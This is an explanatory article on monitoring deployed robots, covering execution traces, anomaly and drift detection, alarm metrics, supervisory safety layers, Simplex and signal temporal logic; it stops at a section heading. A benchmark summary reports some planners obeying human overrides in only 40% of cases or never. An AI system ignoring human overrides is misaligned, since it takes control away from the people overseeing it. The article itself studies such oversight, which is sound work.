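# Monitoring robots after deployment: how execution watchers detect anomalies, policy violations and behavioural drift

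## What an execution watcher observes and what it looks for

An execution watcher is software that reads the record a robot produces while it works and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. In many newer robots, the control policy, the program that turns observations into actions, is a neural network trained on human demonstrations. The most capable of these networks are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which map camera images and a verbal instruction to movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes VLA models as highly sensitive to lighting, to the shape and position of objects and to the phrasing of instructions. It argues that a deployed robot will eventually meet a situation that leads to an error, however much training data its makers collect. A watcher tries to catch the error during the run, which is one attempt at one task, from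 the start to success, failure or a timeout. Research papers usually call a run an episode or a rollout.

The word "policy" has two meanings in this field. In robot learning it means the control policy. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in surveying methods for proving that a policy meets a written specification. In the management of computer systems, a policy is a rule about what a system may do. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses this second sense, as in its "Policy Guard", a component that checks force and speed limits, but it also mentions learned policies. An operating rule is a written limit on what the robot may do, such as a speed limit near people. A policy violation is a breach of an operating rule, usually by a control policy.

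### The execution trace

The execution trace is the time-stamped record of a robot's observations, commands, sensor readings and events during a run. Qin and colleagues list the signals their watcher uses: controller state, sensor readings, motion trajectories, progress against time, signs of completion, retry counts and changes in the surroundings. For an arm with cameras, this means images from the wrist and a fixed viewpoint, joint positions, contact forces and motor commands. Retry counts take almost no storage but can still help detect a problem. If an arm closes its gripper on the same cup for the fourth time, something is probably wrong, even if each movement looks ordinary.

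An execution watcher can also use a learned control policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it turns images into actions. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) read these activations from one layer of a VLA model at every step. They average the activations separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then join the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. The list is hard for a person to interpret, but a second, much smaller network can learn which patterns tend to come before a failure. Using this signal requires access to the inside of the model, whereas joint positions and camera images are available on almost any robot.

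Most signals travel through middleware, software that passes messages between the robot's separate programs. A common choice is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which is a set of libraries and tools despite its name. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a complete redesign of an earlier system that had sped up research but lacked features that commercial robots need. The current long-term release came out in May 2026 and will be supported until May 2031, according to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* The programs in a ROS 2 system are called nodes, and *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes three ways they exchange data. A topic is a channel on which nodes publish a continuous stream, such as camera images, for any other node to receive. A service is a request for an immediate answer.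 An action is a long task, such as driving across a room, that reports its progress and that the requesting node can cancel. A watcher can subscribe to the same topics as the rest of the robot's software without any change to the control policy.

A tool called ros2 bag subscribes to chosen topics and writes their messages to a file. In the official ROS 2 tutorial, *Recording and playing back data*, a 48-second recording of a simulated turtle holds 3,004 position messages and 9 movement commands, one for each key press. A watcher that compares commands with movements therefore has to line up streams with very different rates. The tool stores service and action traffic only if the developer has switched on a feature called introspection, and it stores internal activations only if someone has written code to publish them. Playing back the turtle recording does not repeat the run exactly, because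 the simulator is sensitive to small changes in timing.

Even a complete recording may leave out the reason for a movement. In *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a 2026 thread on the ROS developers' forum, one developer complains that ros2 bag captures what a robot did but not which safety rule made it do so. Another replies that tools for tracing requirements already exist, but agrees that getting from "what happened" to "why" needs better tooling. A third posts a sample record from an add-on that sits between the planner and the wheels. In it, the planner commanded a forward speed of 0.8 m/s, the add-on sent 0.0, and the cause is listed as wheel slip. If the trace contained only the 0.0, a reader could tell that the robot was standing still but not that a safety function had stopped it.

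A mobile manipulator, which is a robot arm on a wheeled base, makes a convenient example. Qin and colleagues describe one that fetches an object from a workspace shared with people. It drives to the object, locates it, grasps it and carries it back, and a person may walk in at any point. Suppose that a person stands 0.8 m away while the robot brakes. With invented numbers and one row for every tenth of a second, part of the trace looks like this:

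| Time (s) | Distance to person (m) | Robot speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

Of the two measured columns, speed is the more reliable because it comes more or less directly from the wheels. Other software estimates distance from camera or laser data, and any error in that estimate directly affects the judgement about whether the robot was too fast.

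### Anomalies, violations and drift

An anomaly is a departure within one run from what normal or successful runs look like. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot reaching for a door handle when another agent blocks its wrist camera's view. A watcher can detect this event even if nobody foresaw it, because the new image resembles none of the images from earlier, normal runs.

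A watcher needs a rule but no history to find a policy violation. Suppose an operating rule limits the fetching robot to 0.30 m/s whenever a person is within 1 m. The robot exceeds that speed in the first four rows of the trace. Those rows are a violation if the rule applies the limit at once, but not if it allows half a second for braking from the first row, because the robot is down to 0.30 m/s after 0.4 s.

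Behavioural drift is a lasting change in a robot's behaviour or results across many runs. If the fetching robot took 0.4 s to slow down in March and takes 0.7 s in June, each June run may look ordinary, and the change shows only when runs are compared over months. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) reports a case from a real humanoid robot that performs a 9.7-minute dance. The robot occasionally loses its balance and recovers a few centimetres further back each time, so it ends about 1.5 m behind its starting point. Roboticists often call that displacement "drift" too, but it occurs within a single run. The behavioural drift is the increase in that displacement since trials three months earlier with the same control policy. The paper gives a change in the calibration of the joints and the motion sensor as the most likely cause, but does not isolate it.

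*Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, mentions ordinary causes of this kind, such as sensor noise that varies with temperature, motors that weaken as the battery discharges, and calibration that shifts under vibration and wear. Some changes do no harm. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) includes a benign drift in its simulated tests that leaves the success rate close to normal. It also simulates wear, and when gripper fingers had a tenth of their usual friction, 37% of runs failed. The experimenters chose the severity of the wear to bring failures near 40%, so the figure doesn't show how much wear a real gripper tolerates.

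The three targets do not always coincide, and the best-documented case is a run that succeeds but is not safe. *SafeStage* (2026) calls this "unsafe success" and includes hazards that persist after the task is nominally over, which a watcher that switches off at completion would miss. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common unsafe success is in simulation by checking runs against up to eight kinds of limit, including 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for an object in transport and 5 mm of movement for a bystander object. In a set of kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of the successful runs broke at least one limit, depending on the control policy. On easier tabletop tasks, one control policy succeeded in 97.6% of its runs and still broke a limit in 18.0%. These shares depend heavily on where the limits are set, since nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm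 counts as a violation. The simulated scenes contain no people. A small trial on a real arm also found unsafe successes.

A robot can also follow every rule and get nothing done. *MANIGUARD* (2026) sorts runs into four outcomes, by whether the run was safe and whether it succeeded. It warns that robots that don't engage with the task inflate the "safe but unsuccessful" group, because a robot that never touches anything has few chances to break a rule. The benchmark therefore also reports how often the robot made contact with the objects in its task.

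Unusual runs are often harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) gives the examples of a fly landing on the table and a person walking past in the background. According to *EqC* (2026), runs in a familiar setting frequently fail because an object slips, something blocks the view or small control errors accumulate. A watcher that measures only unfamiliarity would therefore interrupt the robot for the fly and might miss the slip.

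### From signal to alarm

Most watchers turn signals into alarms in the same way. At each moment the software computes a score from the trace, with higher scores when trouble seems more likely. In the door-handle example, the score is the distance between the numerical features of the current image and those of the most similar image from normal runs. Podolinsky and colleagues compute theirs with a small trained network and note that it need not be a probability. The watcher raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which may be constant or may vary over the run, as in *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for VLA models. Developers often set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the ranked scores of past successful runs. Some designs add another check before the alarm. Rolland and colleagues pass each flagged image to a vision-language model, which compares it with a reference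 image and discards harmless anomalies. In their tests, this removed many false alarms but also suppressed a few correct ones.

Choosing a response is separate from detecting a problem. Qin and colleagues allow the robot to continue, pause, stop, return to an earlier safe state or hand over to a person. In their example of a fetching task, the robot pauses under human supervision when a person enters its proximity zone and resumes once the area is clear.

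Ten invented runs are enough to show how researchers grade a watcher. Six succeed and four fail, and the threshold is 0.60.

| Run | Outcome | Highest score | Time of alarm (s) | Time of failure (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.10 | none | – |
| 2 | success | 0.20 | none | – |
| 3 | success | 0.25 | none | – |
| 4 | success | 0.35 | none | – |
| 5 | success | 0.45 | none | – |
| 6 | success | 0.70 | 3.0 | – |
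| 7 | failure | 0.40 | none | 7.0 |
| 8 | failure | 0.65 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 9 | failure | 0.80 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | failure | 0.90 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the watcher raises an alarm at any time, here one in six, or 17%. The detection rate is the share of failures that it flags, here three in four, or 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.38 would catch run 7 and raise the detection rate to 100%, but it would also cause a false alarm on run 5, doubling the false-alarm rate to 33%. Some papers combine detections and false alarms into a single measure, balanced accuracy. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that this measure gives equal weight to failures caught and successful runs without an alarm. At the original threshold, these rates are 75% and 83%, so balanced accuracy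 is their average, 79%.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. For example, four failed runs and six successful ones make 24 pairs. If the failed run scores higher in 21 of them, the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. The figure depends on what counts as a case. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports one AUROC for whole runs and another for single time steps, and the two are not interchangeable.

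Lead time is the time of failure minus the time of the alarm. It is 1.5 s in run 8, 0.5 s in run 9 and minus 1.0 s in run 10, where the alarm came too late to prevent the failure. Yet run 10 has the highest score, so it raises the AUROC as much as any run can. Podolinsky and colleagues object to the common reliance on AUROC for this reason, and they count a detection only if it comes no later than the failure. By that standard, the watcher detects two of the four failures. The measure depends on accurate failure times. They define the time of failure as the moment of an obvious mistake, or of a stall that calls for intervention, and two people watching the same video could easily disagree about that moment by half a second.

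All these definitions classify runs by whether the task succeeded. If a watcher correctly reported a robot for speeding in an otherwise successful run, the report would therefore count as a false alarm. For policy violations, a run has to count as good if the robot followed the rules, whether or not it completed the task.

Researchers disagree most about where the score should come from and where the watcher should sit, and four views stand out. Qin and colleagues place the watcher in a supervisory layer outside the control policy, with the authority to interrupt the policy. Manganaris and colleagues survey a tradition in which researchers write requirements in a formal language, so that a program can compute from a trace whether the robot met them and by what margin. Agia builds a watcher from successful runs and a description of the task, and treats erratic action plans or stalled progress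 as signs of failure. *SAFE* takes the fourth view, that a watcher should learn to recognise signs of failure from recorded failures.

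## The view that watching belongs in a separate supervisory layer

Robot developers often spread safety logic through the software that chooses the robot's actions, in prompts, retry loops and controller code. Qin and colleagues argue that this makes the logic hard to inspect or adapt to a new setting. They would move the rules, the watcher and the authority to interrupt into a separate layer. An engineer could then lower a speed limit without rewriting the planner, and could more easily tell after a failure whether the plan, the skill or the rule was at fault.

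### Permission before and during execution

In this design, the decision-making program, which Qin and colleagues call the agent, cannot move the robot directly. The agent, which may be a planner built on a large language model, interprets the goal and requests a skill, such as navigating or grasping. Each skill has a machine-readable description that lists its starting conditions, expected result, required permissions, level of risk and a way to undo it. Grasping, for example, can start only when the object is visible and the arm is ready. The expected result is a secured object, and the robot can undo the action by letting go and retracting.

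The supervisory layer checks each request twice before the robot moves. An admission gate determines whether the robot may use the skill under present conditions. A policy guard then checks the details of the request and can allow, refuse or change it, or refer it to a person. In the fetching example, the guard allows the grasp but reduces its force and speed because people share the workspace.

A request that was acceptable at the start can become dangerous when somebody walks in, so the Execution Watcher keeps reading the trace while the skill runs. It has four functions. Progress tracking checks the task's progress against time, including timeouts and repeated retries. Constraint monitoring compares measurements such as force, speed and position with the operating rules. Rules about the order and timing of events may need a formal language such as temporal logic. Anomaly detection covers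 problems that may not break any rule, such as an unstable grasp. Escalation passes the problem to a person or to the software that handles recovery.

The response depends on the signal. Too many retries lead to a referral, a missing result starts a recovery routine, and a person entering the area causes a pause. Instability triggers a rollback to an earlier safe state. Unlike cancelling a file transfer, rolling back a robot can require further movement that may also fail, such as putting down a glass it has lifted.

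Qin and colleagues adapt the layer to different places with environment profiles, which set admission rules, limits, watcher thresholds and conditions for calling a person. The four profiles are Sim-Relaxed, Real-Restricted, Human-Shared and Test-Audit. When the robot moves from a simulator to a workshop with people in it, only the profile changes, while the planner and skills stay the same. This is convenient, but the watcher's sensitivity then depends on somebody having chosen the right profile.

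### The Simplex architecture

Engineers were separating safety from control long before robots used learned control policies. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* gives the example of Canadian nuclear regulation, which requires power plants to keep their safety systems completely separate from their control systems. The closest predecessor of the supervisory layer is the Simplex architecture, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge as a forerunner. Crenshaw (2008), citing a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Purdue University's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated primary controller and an older secondary one based on the 747's.

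*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that switches between two controllers. An unverified high-performance controller normally drives the machine, while a more conservative one stands by. Engineers work out in advance a set of states, called the region of attraction, from which the conservative controller can provably return the machine to stable operation. A decision module switches controllers when it detects that the machine is about to leave that region. For a robot following a path, the state is its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. If engineers overestimate the region, the switch may come too late, and if they underestimate it, the machine spends much of its time under the slower, conservative controller.

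Jäger and colleagues tried this on a physical mobile robot whose high-performance controller had learned by imitation. The decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands.

Simplex switches to its backup controller while the backup can still rescue the machine. Qin and colleagues' watcher mostly reacts to violations that have already begun, and they don't prove that its recovery routines will work. In the April version of their results, rollback succeeded in 54.1% of cases, partly because there is no way to undo some skills. *PIER* (2026) describes a gate for robot manipulation that also lacks a verified backup controller, and warns against equating its checks with the guarantees of runtime assurance, the field that includes Simplex. That warning also applies to Qin and colleagues' watcher. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical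 Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the verified backup for machines that use large AI models. Their separate layer would take its thresholds from testing and its monitors from formal verification, so it would complement both methods.

### When the control policy can change without a new safety case

A separate layer is attractive mainly because developers could retrain or replace the control policy without repeating the safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is true. One condition is that the control policy can reach the motors only through this layer. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their layer, but they assume that it is the only channel, and somebody has to check that on a real robot. In ROS 2, for instance, a second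 node that publishes to the wheels' command topic would bypass the layer.

A gate can also become unreliable if it judges proposals one at a time. Suppose it wrongly admits a dangerous action 5% of the time, and the planner keeps submitting alternatives until one passes. If all the alternatives are dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after ten tries and 92% after fifty. This can happen even if the planner isn't hostile, since many planners retry after a rejection. Wan and colleagues prove that the gate's error rate holds for every possible planner only if the gate certifies the whole set of permitted actions at once. Fixed rules, like those at Qin and colleagues' gate, produce the same decision for the same request in the same situation, so the statistical risk lies in the estimate of the situation.

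No gate can remove that risk. Suppose a person may be standing behind a shelf, and the sensor readings are the same whether or not anyone is there. The robot should wait if someone is there and move if the aisle is empty. Wan and colleagues show that the gate cannot let the robot through an empty aisle more often than through an occupied one. If the designers tolerate a 5% risk of moving when a person is there, the robot will move through the empty aisle at most 5% of the time, unless the gate gets information that distinguishes the two cases.

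### The simulation and its results

Qin and colleagues tested their layer on a mobile manipulator in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The tasks included navigation, manipulation and combinations of the two. They ran 1,000 trials per condition, and about half contained a request that the robot had no permission to make. In the rest, the simulator introduced one of six equally likely violations during execution: excessive force, excessive speed, too many retries, a missing result, entry into a forbidden zone or a person coming too close.

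The gate and the guard together blocked 96.2% of the unauthorized requests. The next table covers violations during execution. Unsafe continuation is the share of violations after which the robot carried on.

| Method | Violations detected | Unsafe continuation |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0% | 100% |
| Rules checked only before execution | 0% | 100% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 35.1% | 64.9% |
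| Separate supervisory layer | 61.3% | 22.2% |

The zeros in the first two rows follow from the design, since those methods stop checking when execution begins. The zeros show that some monitoring during execution is necessary, but not that it has to be in a separate layer. The third row is a better comparison for judging whether a separate layer is needed, because those skills monitor themselves.

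The watcher did worst at detecting human proximity violations, the hazard that most directly involves people. In the April version, it detected 69.7% of excessive retries, 69.1% of force violations, 67.9% of missing results, 66.7% of speed violations and 53.9% of zone violations, but just 24.2% of proximity violations (24.8% in the revised version). A thousand trials contain only about 83 violations of each type, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap for proximity is far too large to be chance.

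### What the 61.3% measures

When a violation occurs, the program decides at random whether the simulated watcher detects it, without examining images or forces. Qin and colleagues call the preset probability of detection the sensitivity. It is 0.3 in Sim-Relaxed, 0.5 in Test-Audit, 0.7 in Real-Restricted and 0.9 in Human-Shared. The profiles are equally likely, so the average sensitivity is 0.60, and the watcher's 61.3% detection rate largely reflects that preset value.

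Qin and colleagues say the match confirms a formula in which the detection rate equals the average sensitivity. They attribute the extra 1.3 percentage points to violations that last several time steps, which give the watcher more than one chance to detect them.

The settings also explain the proximity result. The program uses proximity only when the sensitivity is above 0.7, which happens only in the Human-Shared profile. That profile applies to a quarter of the trials, and a quarter of 90% is 22.5%, close to the reported 24.8%.

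To pre-empt the objection that their result is circular, Qin and colleagues gave all four profiles the same sensitivity, varied it from 0 to 1 and ran 1,000 trials at each setting. They argue that the results show a real trade-off between detection and unsafe continuation. At a setting of 0.5, however, the watcher detected only 39.6% of violations, not the 50% the formula predicts. The missing proximity signal explains most of the gap. With one of the six types invisible, the expected rate is 5/6 × 0.5, or 41.7%. The same correction works at the other settings. In this table, the second column is the expected rate if the watcher ignores proximity at settings up to 0.7 and includes it above that.

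| Sensitivity | Expected detection | Reported detection | Reported unsafe continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 16.5% | 63.1% |
| 0.4 | 33.3% | 31.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| 0.6 | 50.0% | 46.9% | 32.7% |
| 0.8 | 80.0% | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The remaining shortfall never exceeds four points and probably comes from forbidden zones, which the watcher recognizes only when the active profile lists them. The sweep therefore confirms that the program follows its settings, but it can't show how often a real watcher would detect a speeding arm.

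The main experiment's 61.3% is also close to 0.60 partly by coincidence. If we allow for the ignored proximity signal, one draw per violation should give about 54%. Repeated chances could explain the difference, as Qin and colleagues suggest, but the sweep shows no sign of this effect.

At a sensitivity of 0, the watcher detects nothing, so the robot should carry on after every violation, yet the reported rate of unsafe continuation is 79.6%. The program apparently counts an ignored violation neither as detected nor as unsafe continuation. In the main experiment, the rates of detection and unsafe continuation add up to 83.5%, which leaves 16.5% of the violations unaccounted for. If the robot carried on in those cases too, unsafe continuation fell from 100% to 38.7%, rather than to the reported 22.2%.

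Qin and colleagues defend the lower sensitivities as a deliberate choice, because a more sensitive watcher would raise more false alarms in permissive surroundings, but they report no false-alarm rate for the watcher. They do report that the layer rejected no legitimate requests. That result applies only to the checks before execution, which compare a request with declared permissions, and even there they expect some false rejections in real use. Without a false-alarm rate, the sweep gives no reason to choose a sensitivity below the maximum, where detection reaches 96.4% and recovery still succeeds 92% of the time. Qin and colleagues also list detection delay among their measures but give no result, so the experiment doesn't show how long an arm would keep pressing before the alarm.

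They reply that the watcher is designed to ignore human proximity where no people should be, and that the low rate is a matter of calibration. This is reasonable for a simulator. But for a real robot in a restricted area, an alarm would be especially useful when a person comes close, because nobody is expected to be there.

### Evidence from two other tests

*EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark by the same group (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), compared four planners in 125 simulated household scenarios, including some in which a skill received an upgrade during the task. In 25 of the scenarios, conditions worsened during the run, for example because a sensor degraded. The planner with a supervisory layer detected 88% of these changes, as did a planner that writes its own code and has no supervisory layer. A planner that scores the feasibility of each action detected 84%, and one that considers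 only task success detected 56%.

The supervisory layer made more difference to how the robot responded. The supervised planner changed its strategy after every change it detected, while the code-writing planner adapted in only 56% of cases. The supervised planner also complied with every human override, compared with 40% for the code-writing planner and none for the other two. But it completed only 69.6% of its tasks, against 88.0% to 89.6% for the others. Part of that loss is harmless, because its success rate was only 52% in the override scenarios, where a person may have told the robot to stop and it should not have finished the task. The code-writing planner and the one that scores feasibility were simplified stand-ins for published systems, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

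*MI9*, by Wang, Singhal and colleagues, describes a comparable layer for software agents. Across 1,033 synthetic scenarios, it detected 99.81% of violations, and false positives made up about 0.01% of its detections. Language models generated the scenarios and judged the results, so these rates may not hold in real use. The layer also blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations while they were happening. A layer can therefore detect nearly all violations and still allow a good deal of harm, particularly on a robot, where a violation may be over in a fraction of a second.

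### Control policies with no separate skills

Qin and colleagues' gate needs a named skill to approve, but many VLA models have none because they produce one continuous stream of movements. Qin and colleagues concede that their design may not apply to such models without restructuring. They suggest limiting the movements, for instance by capping the gripper's speed or keeping it within a fixed space. Another option is a hybrid, in which a planner requests skills and a learned control policy carries out each one. The gate can then approve "grasp the cup" but does not control how the hand closes, so the watcher has to supervise that part.

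In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin and colleagues also propose wrapping a VLA model in an external rule checker and a trace logger. This setup would be enough to test whether the robot performs forbidden actions and obeys human overrides. The model would remain opaque, so a checker could detect that the arm was moving too fast but not what the model was trying to do.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, show that a safeguard can work on an end-to-end model without dividing its behavior into skills. Their software checks whether changes in the camera image agree with the robot's measured position and recent actions. If the arm has moved but the image hasn't changed, the image may be out of date. For disturbances that look recoverable, the software constructs alternative versions of the image and accepts one only after checking the movements that would result. If it can't recover reliably,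 it starts a limited safe-failure procedure. The software improved task success by 7.0 percentage points when actions drifted from the commands and by 9.8 points when images arrived late. This kind of check covers disturbances to the robot's inputs and movements, but it would not detect a broken rule if the images and movements agreed.

### Very fast control loops

A separate supervisory layer adds delay. Qin and colleagues measured about 0.26 microseconds per watcher step, but only inside their simulation program. They expect each service call in a real ROS 2 system to add 100 to 500 microseconds. They describe the delay as orders of magnitude shorter than a typical control cycle, which they put at 1 to 10 ms for manipulation. That is true of the computation alone, but with messaging included, a single call could take up 10% to 50% of a 1 ms cycle.

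They accept that their layer is unsuitable for motor control that runs faster than once per millisecond and for reflexes such as collision avoidance. For those, they would put the protection in the controller or in a hardware interlock, a physical mechanism that blocks a dangerous movement. A robot could have both a hardware limit on contact force and a slower watcher for retries, zones and missing results. The worst delay can also be much longer than the average. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average one.

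### When the watcher itself fails

If the supervisory layer crashes, the robot can either carry on unsupervised (failing open) or halt (failing closed). Qin and colleagues choose to halt by default, but concede that this can itself cause a failure when timing matters. For example, an arm that stops while passing someone a hot pan may leave both of them in a bad position. Wang and colleagues make the same point about software, where abruptly shutting down a trading agent may leave its investments unprotected.

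A drone cannot simply stop in mid-air. *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System*, from the University of Illinois, describes a version of Simplex that runs a minimal set of essential control software alongside the main flight controller, so the drone can keep flying safely after an attack shuts the main controller down. Such a backup gives the robot an alternative to halting or continuing unsupervised, but somebody has to build and test it for each type of robot.

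The layer can also fail while it is still running. A badly written rule may block legitimate work or allow something dangerous, and a recovery routine without a proper stopping condition may retry forever. Qin and colleagues call for redundancy, formal checks of the rules and a simple watchdog that steps in when the layer stops responding. As an example of extensive redundancy, the Boeing 777 has three parallel control channels, each with processors from three different manufacturers, so a flaw in one design is less likely to disable them all.

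Extra copies of the layer do not help if every copy receives the same wrong information. If the control policy and the watcher both rely on a camera that misses a person, the policy may steer the robot toward that person and the watcher may detect nothing wrong. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report its uncertainty with its result, and report "unknown" in conditions it was not built for. The supervisory layer can then slow the robot when the software cannot determine whether anyone is there.

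## The view that traces should be checked against written rules

A supervisory layer can enforce a limit only if a program can check whether the robot is keeping to it. Runtime verification means writing the limit in a formal language and checking a single execution against it, either live or from a recording. Engineers can also verify a system before release, but Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that even if a system is safe with a probability of 0.99, the current run may be among the unsafe 1%.

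The case for written rules is strong. Checking a speed limit means comparing two numbers, so a program that has the right numbers always gets the right answer. The check needs no examples of good or bad runs, which helps on the first day of a new task, when there are none. It works for both a hand-written controller and a VLA model because it uses only the robot's movements. The alarm also identifies the broken rule, so an engineer can tell whether to inspect the brakes or the gripper first.

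Written rules cover only what somebody thought to include, so a blocked camera raises no alarm if nobody wrote a rule about it. One partial remedy is to describe what the robot may do and reject everything else. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) does this for a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. Its model sets out every permitted order of events, and the monitor rejects a run at the first event that doesn't fit, such as a move to a waypoint outside the rover's instructions, even if nobody foresaw that mistake. But the model consists of events like "move to waypoint 3" and "radiation level red", so this kind of monitor can't detect a problem that produces no such event, such as a cup slipping out of a gripper.

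### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Many rules for robots involve quantities that change over time, and engineers often write them in signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004. Manganaris and colleagues explain that STL extends an older logic of true-or-false statements to measured quantities and specific time intervals. An STL rule combines simple comparisons, such as "speed is below 0.25 m/s", using "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", along with operators for time, chiefly "always" and "eventually within".

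Besides a verdict, STL gives a margin called robustness, which is positive when the robot meets the rule and negative when it breaks it. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, illustrate this with a signal that must always stay at or below 1.1. One signal peaks just under the limit and has a robustness of +0.048. Another overshoots by as much as 0.198, so its robustness is −0.198. The margin of a longer rule comes from the margins of its parts:

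| Expression | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed below 0.25 | 0.25 minus the speed |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A, during a period | the smallest margin of A in the period |
| eventually A, within a period | the largest margin of A in the period |

Suppose the fetching robot has to follow this rule: whenever a person is within 1 m, speed must fall below 0.25 m/s within 0.5 s. In STL it becomes

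always (if distance < 1.0, then eventually within 0.5 s, speed < 0.25).

"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of the robustness values of "not A" and B. In the first row of the example trace, the person is 0.8 m away, so the robustness of "not (distance < 1.0)" is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. For the speed, the program uses the lowest value in the next half second, which is 0.28 m/s at the last sample. That gives 0.25 − 0.28 = −0.03. The robustness at the first sample is therefore max(−0.2, −0.03) = −0.03, a violation. With the earlier limit of 0.30 m/s, it would have been +0.02.

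The program checks exactly what the engineer wrote, even if the engineer meant something else. This rule requires the speed to drop below 0.25 m/s at least once every half second, so a robot can obey it while travelling at 0.6 m/s beside a person, as long as it dips briefly to 0.24 m/s every half second. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this loophole in a rule for a simulated car, which requires a car that strays too far from the centre of its lane to return close to the centre within five seconds and stay there for at least five seconds.

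### Comparing metres with metres per second

The last step of the calculation compared −0.2 metres with −0.03 metres per second. These are different kinds of quantity, so the result depends on the units. If the software recorded speed in millimetres per second and left distance in metres, it would compare −0.2 with −30, and the robustness would be −0.2. The verdict would stay the same, because changing units never changes a sign. But the robustness would now reflect the person's distance instead of the robot's speed, which matters if somebody uses it to rank violations or to warn before it reaches zero.

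A simple remedy is to divide each margin by its own limit. The distance margin becomes −0.2/1.0, or −20%, and the speed margin becomes −0.03/0.25, or −12%. The larger is −12%, which means that even at its slowest, the robot was 12% over the speed limit. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) do something similar with a monitor that estimates distances from images. They divide the error in each estimate by its own scaling factor before finding the largest.

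Scaling does not remove another distortion. If the person had stood 0.99 m away, the unscaled margins would be −0.01 for distance and −0.03 for speed, and the robustness would be −0.01, which looks like a near miss. Moving the person one centimetre further away would have satisfied the rule, but the robot controls only its own speed. Yamaguchi and colleagues support a variant of STL that separates inputs from outputs and treats the inputs as fixed. It gives −0.03 for a person at any distance under 1 m. If nobody came that close, the margin is infinite, which shows that the rule never applied. Without that information, a month with no violations might only mean that nobody came within 1 m of the robot.

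### Why a verdict can stay undecided

The calculation used all six rows of the trace, but a watcher on a moving robot receives them one at a time. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) compute, at each step, the lowest and highest robustness the finished run could still have. The robot has met the rule if both are positive and broken it if both are negative. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes as one of the three verdicts a standard online monitor can give.

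The next table applies this method to the first sample of the trace, assuming the robot's speed can be anything from 0 to 1 m/s. The last column also assumes that the brakes can reduce the robot's speed by at most 0.1 m/s in each tenth of a second.

| Time (s) | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Highest possible with limited brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
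| 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The verdict stays open until the half second is over, because the robot could still have braked hard enough at 0.4 s. If it had reached 0.24 m/s at 0.3 s, the monitor could have reported success immediately. Rules with deadlines therefore give little early warning of violations. By contrast, one bad sample violates a plain "always" rule, but the monitor cannot confirm that the rule was met until the period ends. Deshmukh and colleagues instead used early verdicts to stop long computer simulations once the answer was certain, which saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments.

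### Rule monitors in ROS

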